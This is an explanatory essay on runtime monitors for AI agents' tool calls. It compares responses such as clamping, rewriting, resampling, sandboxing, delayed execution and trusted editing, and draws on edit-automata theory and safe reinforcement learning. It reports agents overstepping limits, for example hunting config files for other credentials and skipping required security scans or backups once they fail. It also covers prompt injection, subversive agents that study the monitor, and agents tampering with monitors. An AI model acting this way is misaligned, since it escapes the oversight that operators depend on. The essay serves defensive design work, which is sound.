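# Responses between allowing and blocking an AI agent's action

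## What can a system do with an agent's action besides allow or block it?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. Agents write software, file expense claims and answer customers' complaints. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the agent finishes or needs a person's input. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition, and counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents.

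The model in an agent proposes each action as a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Other software, not the model, carries out the call and returns the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* compares this to a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and the model chooses when and how to call them. In a shop's customer-service system, for example, the model might call "process_refund" with a single argument, "amount", set to 900.

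An agent's call to send money is only a few words of structured text until a program runs it. Before any money moves, other software can read the call, compare it with a rule, change it or set it aside. The monitor is the program, model or person that judges a proposed action before it takes effect.

Monitors include executable code that developers compile from company policies, models trained to assess tool calls, and language models that check a call against a policy (*Think Before You Act*, 2026). Judging actions differs from filtering text. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine, which a general content filter will judge by the surrounding words and not by the fact that it can't be undone. Some monitors also check several calls together. In an example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a customer-service agent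 opens sensitive records before authenticating the user, and only the order of the two steps is wrong.

The cloud provider AWS puts the monitor in a gateway between agents and their tools. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway checks every request outside the agent's code, so the rules hold however a developer built the agent. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for such systems, also treats the agent as untrusted and places the check between it and the tools. But a monitor can only judge calls that reach it before they run. When a Claude model uses a tool that runs on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, the developer's software usually sees the call only after it has run.

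A system also needs a default for when no rule fits or the check itself crashes. AWS's gateway denies every call that no policy permits. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can attach "hooks", small programs that run before each tool call. Anthropic warns in the documentation that a crashed or timed-out hook usually doesn't stop the call unless the developer has turned on blocking for that case.

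In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) divide the task into three problems: specifying a rule, verifying whether a plan satisfies it, and enforcing it when the plan doesn't. Allowing and blocking are the two simplest answers to the enforcement problem. A graded response is any response to a proposed action besides running it unchanged or refusing it outright. Errico's specification includes "modify" and "defer" alongside "allow" and "deny", and a Claude Code hook can change a call's arguments or defer the call.

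### A $900 refund under a $500 limit

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule, written in the access-rule language Cedar, that lets a single named user process refunds of "$500 or less". Suppose a customer-service agent has the same limit. A customer writes that an espresso machine arrived broken. The order came to $900, and the agent proposes refunding all of it.

If the monitor allows the call, the customer gets $900. That may well be fair, but it breaks the policy, and if the complaint is fraudulent, the shop loses the full $900.

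If the monitor blocks the call, no part of the action happens. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* shows how to build such a gate with a $1,000 limit. The gate allows a $500 refund and blocks a $2,000 one, with no other outcome possible. In the espresso case, the customer doesn't even get the $500 that the policy would have permitted, unless the agent tries something else or hands the case to a person.

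Clamping replaces an out-of-bounds parameter with a permitted value, usually the nearest one. If an agent requests a $900 refund and the limit is $500, the monitor changes 900 to 500 and the refund goes through immediately. Claude Code does this with time limits: if the agent requests a longer timeout for a command than the maximum, the software runs the command with the maximum instead. Clamping doesn't check whether the customer should have received a refund at all, and if nobody tells the agent about the change, it may write to the customer that $900 is on its way.

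Rewriting executes an altered version of the action, and the change can involve more than adjusting a number. For example, a monitor could turn a $900 refund into a $500 refund plus a request to a supervisor for the other $400. This is called trusted editing when a more trusted model or a person makes the change. In Claude Code, a hook can replace the full set of arguments a tool runs with. Claude Code then applies its permission rules to the new arguments rather than the agent's originals, which is sensible because an edit can also be wrong.

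The monitor can also resample, which means discarding the call and having the agent propose another, with or without giving a reason. If the agent proposes a $900 refund, for example, the monitor might explain that refunds above $500 need a supervisor. The agent can then ask for $500 or write to the supervisor. Without the reason, it has to guess and may propose $900 again. In practice, resampling and blocking differ little, because a refusal with an explanation, as in Claude Code's automatic approval mode, encourages the agent to try again.

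A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and systems an action can affect. In a sandbox, the call would run for the full $900 against a test copy of the payment system. Staff could see what the agent was about to do, and the customer would receive no money until someone repeated the refund in the real system. Refunds are a poor fit for sandboxing because they are meant to affect the outside world. Running a program's tests is a much better fit. A sandbox also doesn't replace a verdict on the action. *AgentTrust* treats the two as separate layers, so a monitor can run on top of any sandbox.

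Delayed execution holds an action, or keeps it reversible, for a set time before it becomes final. The $900 refund waits in a queue until the next morning, and staff can cancel it before then. If nobody does, the customer gets the full amount a day late. Errico recommends deferral when it is unclear from the context whether an action is legitimate, such as when an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window.

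| Response | What changes | What becomes of the $900 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | The action: one value in it | A $500 refund, now |
| Rewriting | The action: any part of it, and in trusted editing the proposer too | A $500 refund, and a request to a supervisor for $400 |
| Resampling | The action, but the agent remains the proposer | Whatever the agent proposes next |
| Sandbox | The place | An entry in a test copy of the payment system |
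| Delayed execution | The time | A $900 refund tomorrow, unless somebody cancels it |

The table has no row for asking a person for approval because that step determines who judges the action. The person still has to allow it, refuse it or choose one of the five responses in the table.

### False alarms and missed harm

A monitor can mistakenly flag a harmless action (a false positive) or pass a harmful one (a false negative). The description of AWS's refund rule permits refunds of $500 or less, but its code tests whether the amount is below 500, so flagging a refund of exactly $500 is a false positive. Passing a $400 refund to someone who never bought anything would be a false negative under the same rule.

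A monitor can easily avoid missing harm by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on computer security, points out that avoiding both errors at once is hard.

Engineers usually report the errors as rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines the false-positive rate as the fraction of benign actions that the monitor blocks, and the false-negative rate as the fraction of dangerous actions that it lets through. Neither one gives the figure that matters most for blocking, which is the share of flagged actions that really are harmful. That share also depends on how rare harm is. Let *h* be the fraction of all actions that are harmful, *d* the fraction of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

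P(harmful, given a flag) = *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 calls, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful calls and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 9 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flagged call in twelve is actually harmful. Catching every harmful call would raise that share only to one in eleven. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to nearly one in two. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector.

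Coding agents seem to face similar odds. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed in a sandbox. The other 720 needed to leave it, and under manual approval each would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. The reviewer can be wrong, and it may have approved some actions it should have refused. Still, if the ratio is roughly right, a system that blocked every action that needed to leave the sandbox would block about a hundred good actions for each bad one.

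False alarms cause lost work, and people's reactions to them can leave a monitor stopping very little. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, or write exceptions so broad that they allow every command beginning with "python". Claude Code's users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and Anthropic worries that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

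Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this problem in network security and proposes waiting times as a way to address it. Something similar is often possible for agents. In a sample of about a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, a Claude model did the classifying, and Anthropic could not see everything that its customers' systems did with the calls.

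### Four sources of a harmful action

The same $900 call can come about in quite different ways. Anthropic distinguishes four.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than anyone authorised. For example, it has read the refund policy but still proposes a $900 refund because the customer is upset and a full refund would close the case. In a similar incident from Anthropic's own log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking.

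Honest mistakes look the same from outside, but the agent has misjudged what its action will do. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. When an agent makes this kind of mistake, the nearest permitted value may be far from the correct one. If the refund agent misread an order for $90.00 as $900, clamping would pay out $500, which is $410 too much.

An attacker can also inject instructions, which is usually called prompt injection. The attacker plants text in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. For example, the complaint about the espresso machine might include an instruction for the agent to issue the refund.

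The last case is an agent with aims of its own. At the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice but evaluated every model for it. The worst version is a subversive agent, which deliberately seeks a harmful result and takes the monitor into account. If it knew about the $500 limit, it might never propose $900.

A monitor that sees only the call cannot tell these cases apart. Anthropic's defence is to block all four, and for a single blocked call the difference hardly matters, since the money stays where it is in every case. The difference matters much more for graded responses, some of which depend on the agent's cooperation. Asking an agent to try again makes more sense if it meant well than if the agent, or whoever has hijacked it, still wants the $900.

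### Usefulness, harm and information

The responses can be compared by how much of the agent's usefulness they preserve, how much harm they stop (including harm the agent intends), and what the agent learns from them about the checks on it. Usefulness covers whether the task gets done, how late, and how much of people's attention it takes.

The first two should be measured together, because either is easy to satisfy alone. Dantas and colleagues combine them in the safe success rate, which is the number of tasks the agent completes correctly without breaking the safety rule, divided by the total number of tasks. A monitor that blocks every tool call never lets the agent break a rule, but it scores zero when the tasks require tool calls.

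The information a response gives the agent is easier to overlook. A Claude Code hook shows the agent its reason when it denies a call, but sends the reason only to a log for developers when it allows or defers one. If the $900 refund is refused without a reason, the agent learns that something about the call was unacceptable. A reason can reveal the exact limit. Knowing the limit helps a well-meaning agent, which can propose $500 for the next customer without wasting anyone's time, but it also shows a subversive agent which refunds the rule will let through. A silent clamp reveals less at first, but the agent can later look up the payment and see that it was $500 instead of $900.

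## What can be achieved by rewriting actions that cannot be achieved by stopping the agent?

Long before there were AI agents, computer scientists studied which rules a monitor can enforce on an untrusted program. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that can only watch a program's actions one at a time and terminate the program when its next action would break the rule. Firewalls and most operating system access checks work this way.

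One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows every action until the first read, and after that it ends the program if it tries to send a message. An agent with access to both private documents and email could run under the same rule.

Computer scientists call a rule like this a safety property, meaning a rule that some "bad thing" never happens. Once the message has gone out, no later action can repair the breach. Formally, let σ be a finite sequence of actions and P(σ) the statement that σ satisfies the rule. P is a safety property if, whenever P(σ) is false, P is also false for every longer sequence that begins with σ. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce any rule that isn't a safety property.

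A monitor that can only stop a program can't enforce many reasonable rules. For example, once a customer has paid, the monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the goods. But it can't make the program deliver them, because the program can stop without doing so.

### Four kinds of monitor

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) modeled the monitor as a machine that takes in the actions a program proposes and outputs a possibly different sequence. They compared four versions. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, much like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own, but it can't drop single actions. An edit automaton can halt the program, drop actions and insert new ones. Replacing an action amounts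 to dropping it and inserting another, so a monitor that rewrites tool calls is a kind of edit automaton.

The machines can be compared using Ligatti and colleagues' two conditions for success, soundness and transparency. Suppose the program proposes a sequence of actions σ, the monitor releases a sequence τ, and P(x) means that x satisfies the rule. Soundness requires P(τ) for every σ. Transparency requires that if P(σ) is true, then τ ≅ σ, where ≅ means that the two sequences have the same effect.

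A monitor that guarantees only soundness enforces the rule conservatively. This is easy, since a monitor that never releases any action does it for every rule. Effective enforcement requires transparency as well. Precise enforcement also requires the monitor to release each action before it considers the next, as long as the program obeys the rule.

Under precise enforcement, if the program can attempt actions in any order, a monitor that edits actions can enforce no more rules than one that only stops the program. All four machines then enforce exactly the safety properties. Any rule that isn't a safety property can be broken by some sequence of actions that a later action would put right. The monitor must have changed something if the program stops at that point, but must have let every action through untouched if the program goes on to put things right. It can't predict which will happen,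 so it will fail in one of the two cases.

A halting monitor can enforce more policies if something else in the system rules out certain sequences of actions. For example, the rule that programs must close their files before they exit isn't a safety property, because an open file counts as a violation until the program closes it. But if developers have already added a closing step at every exit, even a halting monitor can let programs open files. Similarly, the monitor could let an agent create temporary credentials if the surrounding software always withdraws them at the end of a session.

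Effective enforcement lets the monitor wait, and this makes editing much more powerful. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate it with a market where anyone who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples, in either order. A program proposes:

take(3); pay(3)

The whole sequence is lawful, but the first step on its own isn't, so a halting monitor has to choose as soon as it sees take(3). If it lets the apples go, the program may stop without paying. If it halts the program, it turns away a customer who would have paid. An edit automaton can hold take(3) back until pay(3) arrives and then release both, so no apples leave the shop without payment.

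An edit automaton can hold back every action until the sequence so far satisfies the rule, and then release them all. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method can effectively enforce any rule that a program can check by looking at one finite run.

Dropping or inserting actions can also be useful without a long wait, but only where a step is redundant. In one of their examples, logging in without authentication and then with it has the same effect as the authenticated login alone, so the monitor can drop the unauthenticated login without knowing what comes next. In another, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. A monitor can therefore insert the step of showing the ticket whenever somebody boards. If showing it again cost another fare, the insertion would overcharge passengers who had obeyed the rule.

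### Tool calls that can't wait

Agents usually can't work with a monitor that delays their actions, because after most tool calls the model needs the result before it can decide what to do next. If the monitor holds a payment until the agent confirms it, and the agent won't confirm until it sees the payment's result, neither will proceed. Ligatti and colleagues recognised this problem for interactive programs in general, and wrote that precise enforcement is often the right standard for them.

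Ray (2026) proved in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it must allow, block or replace each of an agent's calls before the call takes irreversible effect. Being able to replace calls doesn't let the monitor enforce any additional rules. For example, a rule might require every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment. Ray's monitor can't, because it can't recall a payment it has released, and blocking the payment would prevent the valid sequence of a payment followed by its confirmation.

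Substitution can still make the agent more useful. If the substitute keeps the agent's history within the rule, some of the work gets done, whereas a monitor that could only block would have stopped the call. For example, blocking the $900 refund and cutting it to $500 enforce the same limit, but only cutting it gets the customer any money. For most tool calls, this is the advantage of rewriting over stopping the agent. Enforcing new kinds of rule requires the ability to hold actions back.

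Some of that ability can be recovered. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that when every action returns a result, monitors can still enforce more than the safety properties, including some rules that require something good to happen eventually. For instance, a monitor might tell the agent that a payment is "queued" and release it once the confirmation comes. When an agent proposes several calls in one turn, the monitor can also read all of them before running any. *MENTOR* (2026) instead keeps the agent from finishing by refusing its final "done" call while duties remain open, up to a preset number of calls.

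How much a monitor can change also depends on the action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions into four kinds. A monitor can both insert and prevent some actions, such as opening a file. It can insert but not prevent others, such as a delay before a request, which it can't remove once the delay has occurred. It can prevent but not insert a third kind, such as decrypting a file, which it can't do on the program's behalf. It can only observe the rest, such as web searches that run on the model provider's servers.

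A monitor can easily stop an email from going out, but it can't simulate sending the email and see what the agent does with the reply before deciding whether to send it. There is no reply unless somebody has received the email. A monitor also can't insert an action that requires a secret key or password it doesn't have. Because of such cases, Khoury and Hallé treat the theoretical power of edit automata as an upper bound on what real monitors can do.

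All these results also assume that the program can't tamper with the monitor. Ligatti and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their theory, along with actions the monitor can't observe. The assumption matters for coding agents because they write and run programs. It doesn't hold if the monitor runs as an ordinary process on the same machine and the agent can edit its files.

Some rules also cannot be checked by watching a single run, no matter how freely the monitor can edit. Suppose an agent may use salary records to answer questions but must not reveal anyone's salary. It writes to a landlord, "Yes, she can afford the flat." How much this reveals depends on what the agent would have written if her salary had been different, and the monitor sees only what the agent did write. Schneider showed that rules about the flow of information have this form. A monitor meant to prevent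 leaks therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file, which also blocks many messages that would have leaked nothing.

### Obeying the rule with the wrong correction

Soundness requires the monitor to turn a forbidden sequence into a permitted one, but it doesn't specify which one. Bielova and Massacci (2008) came across this gap by accident in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*. As an exercise, they tried to derive Ligatti and colleagues' apple-market automaton from the same researchers' general theorem, and failed. They then built a second automaton by following the theorem's proof and compared the two. Both automata released the lawful purchase when the sequence was lawful, but they behaved quite differently on unlawful sequences.

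| Proposed actions | Released by the drawn automaton | Released by the automaton built from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2) | warn; take(2); pay(2) | Nothing |
| take(1); pay(2); take(2) | warn | Nothing |
| pay(1); browse; pay(2); take(2); browse | browse; warn | Nothing |

In the top row, a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, and then buys two apples. Bielova and Massacci interpret the original description as requiring a warning about the unpaid apple, after which the browsing and the purchase should go ahead. The drawn automaton comes close to this. The automaton built from the theorem is both sound and transparent, but it holds back every action forever because no later action can make the whole sequence lawful.

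For an agent, the equivalent would be a single forbidden call in the morning that silently cancels the rest of the day's work. No developer would ask for that, but the formal definitions allow it. The drawn automaton is also unreliable. In the middle row, it issues a warning and drops a purchase that Bielova and Massacci expected it to release.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes the same difficulty for anyone who specifies an edit automaton directly, since they must work out both what to enforce and how to correct each violation. Cassar proposes writing only the rule, as a logical formula, and having software derive the monitor from it. This saves labour and removes a source of mistakes. But the derivation method then determines the correction, and in the part that Cassar worked out, the correction is always to suppress the offending action.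 A developer who wanted the monitor to make a backup or ask a supervisor would still have to specify that.

The choice is easier when few actions are acceptable. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, applied edit automata to the small computers that run pumps and other industrial machinery. A separate device sits between each controller and the machinery. If malware has taken over the controller, the device suppresses wrong commands and issues the right command itself if the controller doesn't. Lanotte and colleagues tested the design on a simulated water-treatment plant, with real monitoring hardware and five kinds of malware.

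An attacker could target the device instead of the controller. According to the paper, this risk is limited because the device has no internet or USB connection and rarely needs an update, since it only enforces a property of the plant and leaves running the plant to the controller. A controller repeats one short cycle of reading sensors, exchanging messages and issuing commands, so engineers can specify which commands are correct at each point. An agent that plans trips or repairs software has no such cycle. At most points it has many acceptable next actions, so a monitor that replaces a bad action has to choose among them.

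### Backups, secrets and read-only roles

Some edits to tool calls are simple enough to specify in advance. For example, when the agent proposes to delete a folder, the monitor can copy the folder first and then let the deletion run. If the agent has already made a copy, a second one rarely does harm. The backup takes some storage and time, but it lets the user undo a mistake. It also protects against an agent that deletes files on purpose, provided the agent can't reach the backup.

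Even so, the edit can defeat what the user wanted. If a customer has asked a company to erase their personal data, a backup means the company still holds the data and hasn't fulfilled the request, even though the deletion runs exactly as the agent proposed.

Another use of rewriting is to remove a secret from an outgoing message. If an agent attaches a log containing a password to a bug report, the report is just as useful with the password removed. But if a colleague who is entitled to the password has asked for it, removing it defeats the purpose of the message. The monitor also has to recognise the secret. Ray distinguishes rules that a program can check exactly, such as a daily cap on payments to one recipient, from rules that depend on a fallible judge, such as one that decides whether an email contains personal information. If the judge misses a secret, the message goes out with the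 secret in it, and the theorems about edit automata do not prevent this.

The monitor can also run a database query under a read-only role when the agent has requested an administrator role. A query that only reads data returns the same answer if both roles can see the same tables, and a query that would have deleted a table fails. The monitor doesn't need to interpret the query or infer the agent's motives. However, tasks that require writing to the database also fail.

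These protections only help if they stay in place when a task goes wrong. Suppose an agent must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, and the scanner is down. The agent may upload the report another way, without scanning it. The user gets the expected result and has no reason to suspect that the scan was skipped. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) measures how often this happens and presents a system, ARGUS, to prevent it.

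In the researchers' first experiment, seven models carried out twelve kinds of task involving files, uploads and database queries, for 756 runs in total. When the researchers made the protective service fail, agents lost a required protection after the failure in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the faults were random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agents still completed the task, so a test that measured only completion would have counted them as successes. Agents also skipped protections in 84 of 251 runs where nothing had failed.

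Giving agents better information did not reliably fix this. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues gave some agents a tool that verified signed evidence about whether a protection was in place. In 68 runs, the tool correctly reported that the protection was not in place, and the agent continued anyway.

ARGUS attaches each obligation to the effect of an action, so the obligation applies whichever tool or plan the agent uses. Every upload needs a valid scan and a valid authorisation, and every file modification needs a separate, identical copy of the original. The copy must come first, because the same two operations in reverse order would not preserve the original. ARGUS also ties evidence to a particular version of a file, so if the agent edits a report after scanning it, the old scan no longer counts.

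After a failure, an agent can propose a new plan, which ARGUS tests on copies of the files. ARGUS then checks the obligations again before each real action, because somebody may have changed a file or withdrawn an authorisation in the meantime.

In the terms of the automata, ARGUS combines suppression with a little editing. If a required backup is missing, it refuses the change to the file and reports the unmet condition, leaving the agent to make the backup and try again. It alters database queries by running them against a restricted view that contains only the permitted rows and no private columns.

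The evaluation compared three arrangements over 864 runs: no defence, blocking with a generic message, and blocking with guidance on how to meet the obligation. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs with no defence, and none occurred in the 576 runs with either version of ARGUS. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected of a correctly built gate that every action has to pass through.

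The effect on usefulness is more informative. While the protective services were failing, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks under blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. But DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly everything under blocking alone, so guidance could add little, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly. The estimated gain for GPT-4o mini is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that reaches zero. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and stronger agents probably need less help to find a permitted route, so a refusal may often be enough for them.

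ARGUS's guarantees hold only if every sensitive action passes through it and someone has written the obligations correctly. They don't cover arbitrary changes in outside systems. Within those limits, the agent's intentions make no difference, since an upload without a scan fails whether the agent forgot the scan or skipped it deliberately. But a subversive agent could still do damage without breaking any written obligation.

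### Edits by a more trusted model or a person

If nobody can write the correction in advance, a more trusted model or a person can edit the action once the agent proposes it. This trusted editing is more flexible than a fixed rule, but it depends much more on how well the editor understands the action.

Even a small edit can require a lot of information, little of which is in the tool call. Turning the $900 refund into a $500 refund and a request for the rest requires knowing the limit, knowing that supervisors can approve more, and recognizing that the customer has a plausible claim. Repairing a command that deletes a directory requires knowing what the directory contains, what the user asked for, and which later steps rely on the files.

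*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) tests one way to set up an editor. Agents operate a simulated phone through tool calls, and a reviewing model checks some of the proposed calls before they run. The reviewer can read the conversation, the tool descriptions and the rules of the interface, but it can't run tools or see the phone's hidden state. It either approves all the calls in the agent's turn or replaces them with one call or one reply to the user, and it must cite evidence for any correction.

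The requirement to cite evidence seems sensible, because an agent may have good reasons for a call that looks odd to an editor with less information. An editor that can't point to a mistake should probably leave the call alone. Each turn in the experiment also has a random 50% chance of being reviewed. Otherwise, reviews might cluster on tasks that were already going badly, and a simple comparison would make the reviewer look worse than it was.

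It's harder to determine when an edit changes the user's meaning. In the theory of edit automata, someone specifies in advance which sequences count as equivalent under the relation ≅. That's easy for apples, but nobody does it for a request like "sort this out with the customer". Suppose the agent drafts an email promising a full refund, and the editor changes it to say that the shop will look into the matter. The new email obeys the refund policy, but it withdraws a promise that the shop's owner may have wanted to make, whereas changing the greeting would have made no difference to anyone. Comparing the text before and after isn't enough to distinguish these edits, so the editor has to judge what the user cares about. If nobody tells the agent about the edit, it may also go on to act as if the customer had been promised a refund.

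A cautious editor could make only changes that add a protection or reduce what the action can affect, and return everything else to the agent or the user. Even then, it would need to notice cases like the erasure request, where the user didn't want the added protection.

Recent measurements suggest that models can improve one another's tool calls. In *ToolRM* (2025), a small model from the Qwen3 family writes a tool call, a second model criticises it, and the first revises its call. Accuracy was 11.4 percentage points higher with a critic trained for the purpose than with no critic. The same critic without this training was only 2 points behind, so most of the gain didn't depend on it. The training also cut the critic's average output from 3,211 tokens to 1,111. The critic and the agent were about the same size, so an editor can be useful without being a much larger model. But both were small,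 and small models make many mistakes that are easy to spot.

A reviewer can also make correct calls worse. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) measures two effects of reviewing tool calls before they run. "Helpfulness" is the percentage of the agent's errors that the reviewer's feedback corrects, and "harmfulness" is the percentage of correct responses that the feedback makes worse. The ratio of benefit to risk was 3 to 1 with OpenAI's o3-mini as the reviewer and 2.1 to 1 with GPT-4o.

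A ratio of 3 to 1 sounds comfortable, but if it compares those two percentages, whether the review is worth having depends on how often the agent is wrong. Let *e* be the share of the agent's calls that are wrong, *H* the share of wrong calls that the reviewer corrects, and *D* the share of correct calls that it spoils. The review leaves more calls correct than before only if:

*eH* > (1 − *e*)*D*, or equivalently *H*/*D* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

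If a reviewer is 3 times as likely to correct a wrong call as to spoil a correct one, it fixes more calls than it spoils only when the agent is wrong more than 25% of the time. With a ratio of 2.1, that threshold rises to about 32%. For example, a hypothetical reviewer corrects 30% of wrong calls and spoils 10% of correct ones. If an agent makes 1,000 calls and gets 400 wrong, the reviewer fixes 120 and spoils 60. If a better agent gets only 100 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 30 and spoils 90.

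So an editor that improves a weak agent's work can make a strong agent's work worse. This is the main difficulty when the editor is less capable than the agent. It may mistake an unfamiliar solution for an error, or pass a harmful step because it doesn't understand what the step does. If it rewrites the whole action, the result will tend to be about as good as the editor's own work, and the user loses much of the benefit of the stronger agent. Changing only one part keeps the rest of the agent's work, but the parts may no longer fit together. Developers can't always avoid this by choosing a more capable editor, since the model they trust most may be an older or smaller one. Researchers have also studied such editing with models told to sabotage their work.

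A person may be better placed than any model to know what the user meant, especially if that person is the user. But people are short of time, and correcting an action takes more thought than accepting it. An engineer who receives a 2,000-line change can delete a dangerous-looking line in a minute, but finding out what else depended on it could take all afternoon and use up much of the time the agent had saved.

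It therefore makes sense to send the editor only the calls that a monitor has flagged. In the previous section's invented example, a monitor flagged 9 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones. Blocking them all stops the 9 and loses the 100. If the editor from the example above handles harmful calls as well as it handles ordinary mistakes, it will repair about 3 of the 9 and spoil about 10 of the 100. Compared with blocking, editing saves about 90 harmless calls but lets about 6 harmful ones through, so it is better only if one harmful call does less damage than losing about 15 harmless ones. An editor that also refuses the calls it can't confidently repair would do better, as long as it can identify them.

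## When does limiting a parameter keep an action both safe and useful?

Clamping requires less judgement than trusted editing, because a rule written in advance determines the new value. Most of the theory behind clamping comes from safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A program learning to fly a drone this way will sometimes crash it, so researchers put a checker between the program and the drone to correct dangerous actions before they run.

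Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 47 papers on systems of this kind. All of these systems depend on a set of verified safe actions. Let *s* be the current situation and *a* the proposed action. The safety function φ(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the checker can verify that *a* is safe in *s*, and 0 otherwise. The set of verified safe actions is then:

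Safe(*s*) = {*a* : φ(*s*, *a*) = 1}

An action belongs in this set only if it does no harm now and leaves at least one safe action afterwards. Otherwise, a car could stay within the rules until it could no longer brake in time. The checker may leave out some safe actions, but it must never include an unsafe one. For the refund agent with a $500 limit, the set contains every refund from $0 to $500.

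### Replacement, projection and masking

Replacement runs the proposed action if it is in the safe set, and otherwise runs a substitute, ψ(*s*):

executed action = *a* if φ(*s*, *a*) = 1, and ψ(*s*) otherwise

The substitute action depends on the situation but not on what the learner proposed. It can be a fixed fallback, such as braking, or a random choice from the safe set. For a $900 refund request, a sensible fallback would be to send the case to a supervisor. A random refund from the safe set, such as $137, would comply with the policy, but the amount would be arbitrary.

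Projection runs the safe action closest to the proposed one:

executed action = the *â* that minimises dist(*a*, *â*), subject to φ(*s*, *â*) = 1

Here dist measures how far apart two actions are. Clamping a number to the nearest permitted value is the simplest case of projection.

Masking offers the learner only safe actions. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the learner chooses *a* in situation *s*. With a list of separate options, masking sets the probability of every unsafe option to zero and scales up the rest:

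π_masked(*a* | *s*) = φ(*s*, *a*) π(*a* | *s*) / Σ π(*a*′ | *s*), where the sum runs over all *a*′ in Safe(*s*)

Suppose an agent would propose the full $900 refund 60% of the time, a $500 refund 30% and a referral to a supervisor 10%. Masking the $900 refund raises the chance of the $500 refund to 75% and of the referral to 25%.

Masking requires the checker to work out the safe options before the learner chooses. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that replacement and projection often take less computation, because the checker only has to find one safe action.

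### Closest by what measure?

The nearest permitted refund to $900 is obviously $500. With two numbers it's less obvious. Suppose the $500 limit covers card refunds and store credit together, and the agent proposes $600 to the card and $300 in credit. The total is $400 too high. With ordinary straight-line distance, the problem is:

minimise (600 − *x*)² + (300 − *y*)², subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 500

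The solution takes $200 off each amount, so the customer gets $400 on the card instead of $600, and $100 in credit instead of $300. This pair is about 283 away from the original. Many customers would prefer $500 on the card and no credit, but that pair isn't chosen because it is about 316 away.

If dist were the total number of dollars changed, both pairs would be 400 away from the original, as would $200 on the card and $300 in credit. The result also changes if the software records store credit in cents. Straight-line distance then counts a $1 change in credit as 100 times as large as a $1 change in the card refund, so nearly the whole cut falls on the card refund. All of these results obey the limit, so safety is no reason to choose one over another.

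Many tool call arguments aren't numbers. Krasowski and colleagues note that it may be impossible to define a distance between actions, especially when they come from a list of separate options. If an agent isn't allowed to write to a certain address, the permitted address with the most similar spelling may belong to a stranger. Two file paths that differ by one character may point to a test database and the only copy of the real one. Cabin classes have an order, but if business class isn't allowed, economy and first class can be equally close to it.

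Somebody can still write down an acceptable substitute for these cases, such as "if business class is not allowed, book economy". This replaces the call with a chosen fallback, which is only as sensible as the person's choice. If nobody has chosen a fallback, the monitor should refuse the call or have the agent propose a different one.

### A benchmark on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues also compared the three methods in a benchmark published in 2023. They trained five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each, on two simulated tasks. One task was balancing an upside-down pendulum, and the other was keeping a drone steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances.

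On the drone task, learners with no protection broke the safety limits during training. All three methods prevented every violation. Replacement, which here used a random safe action, earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection.

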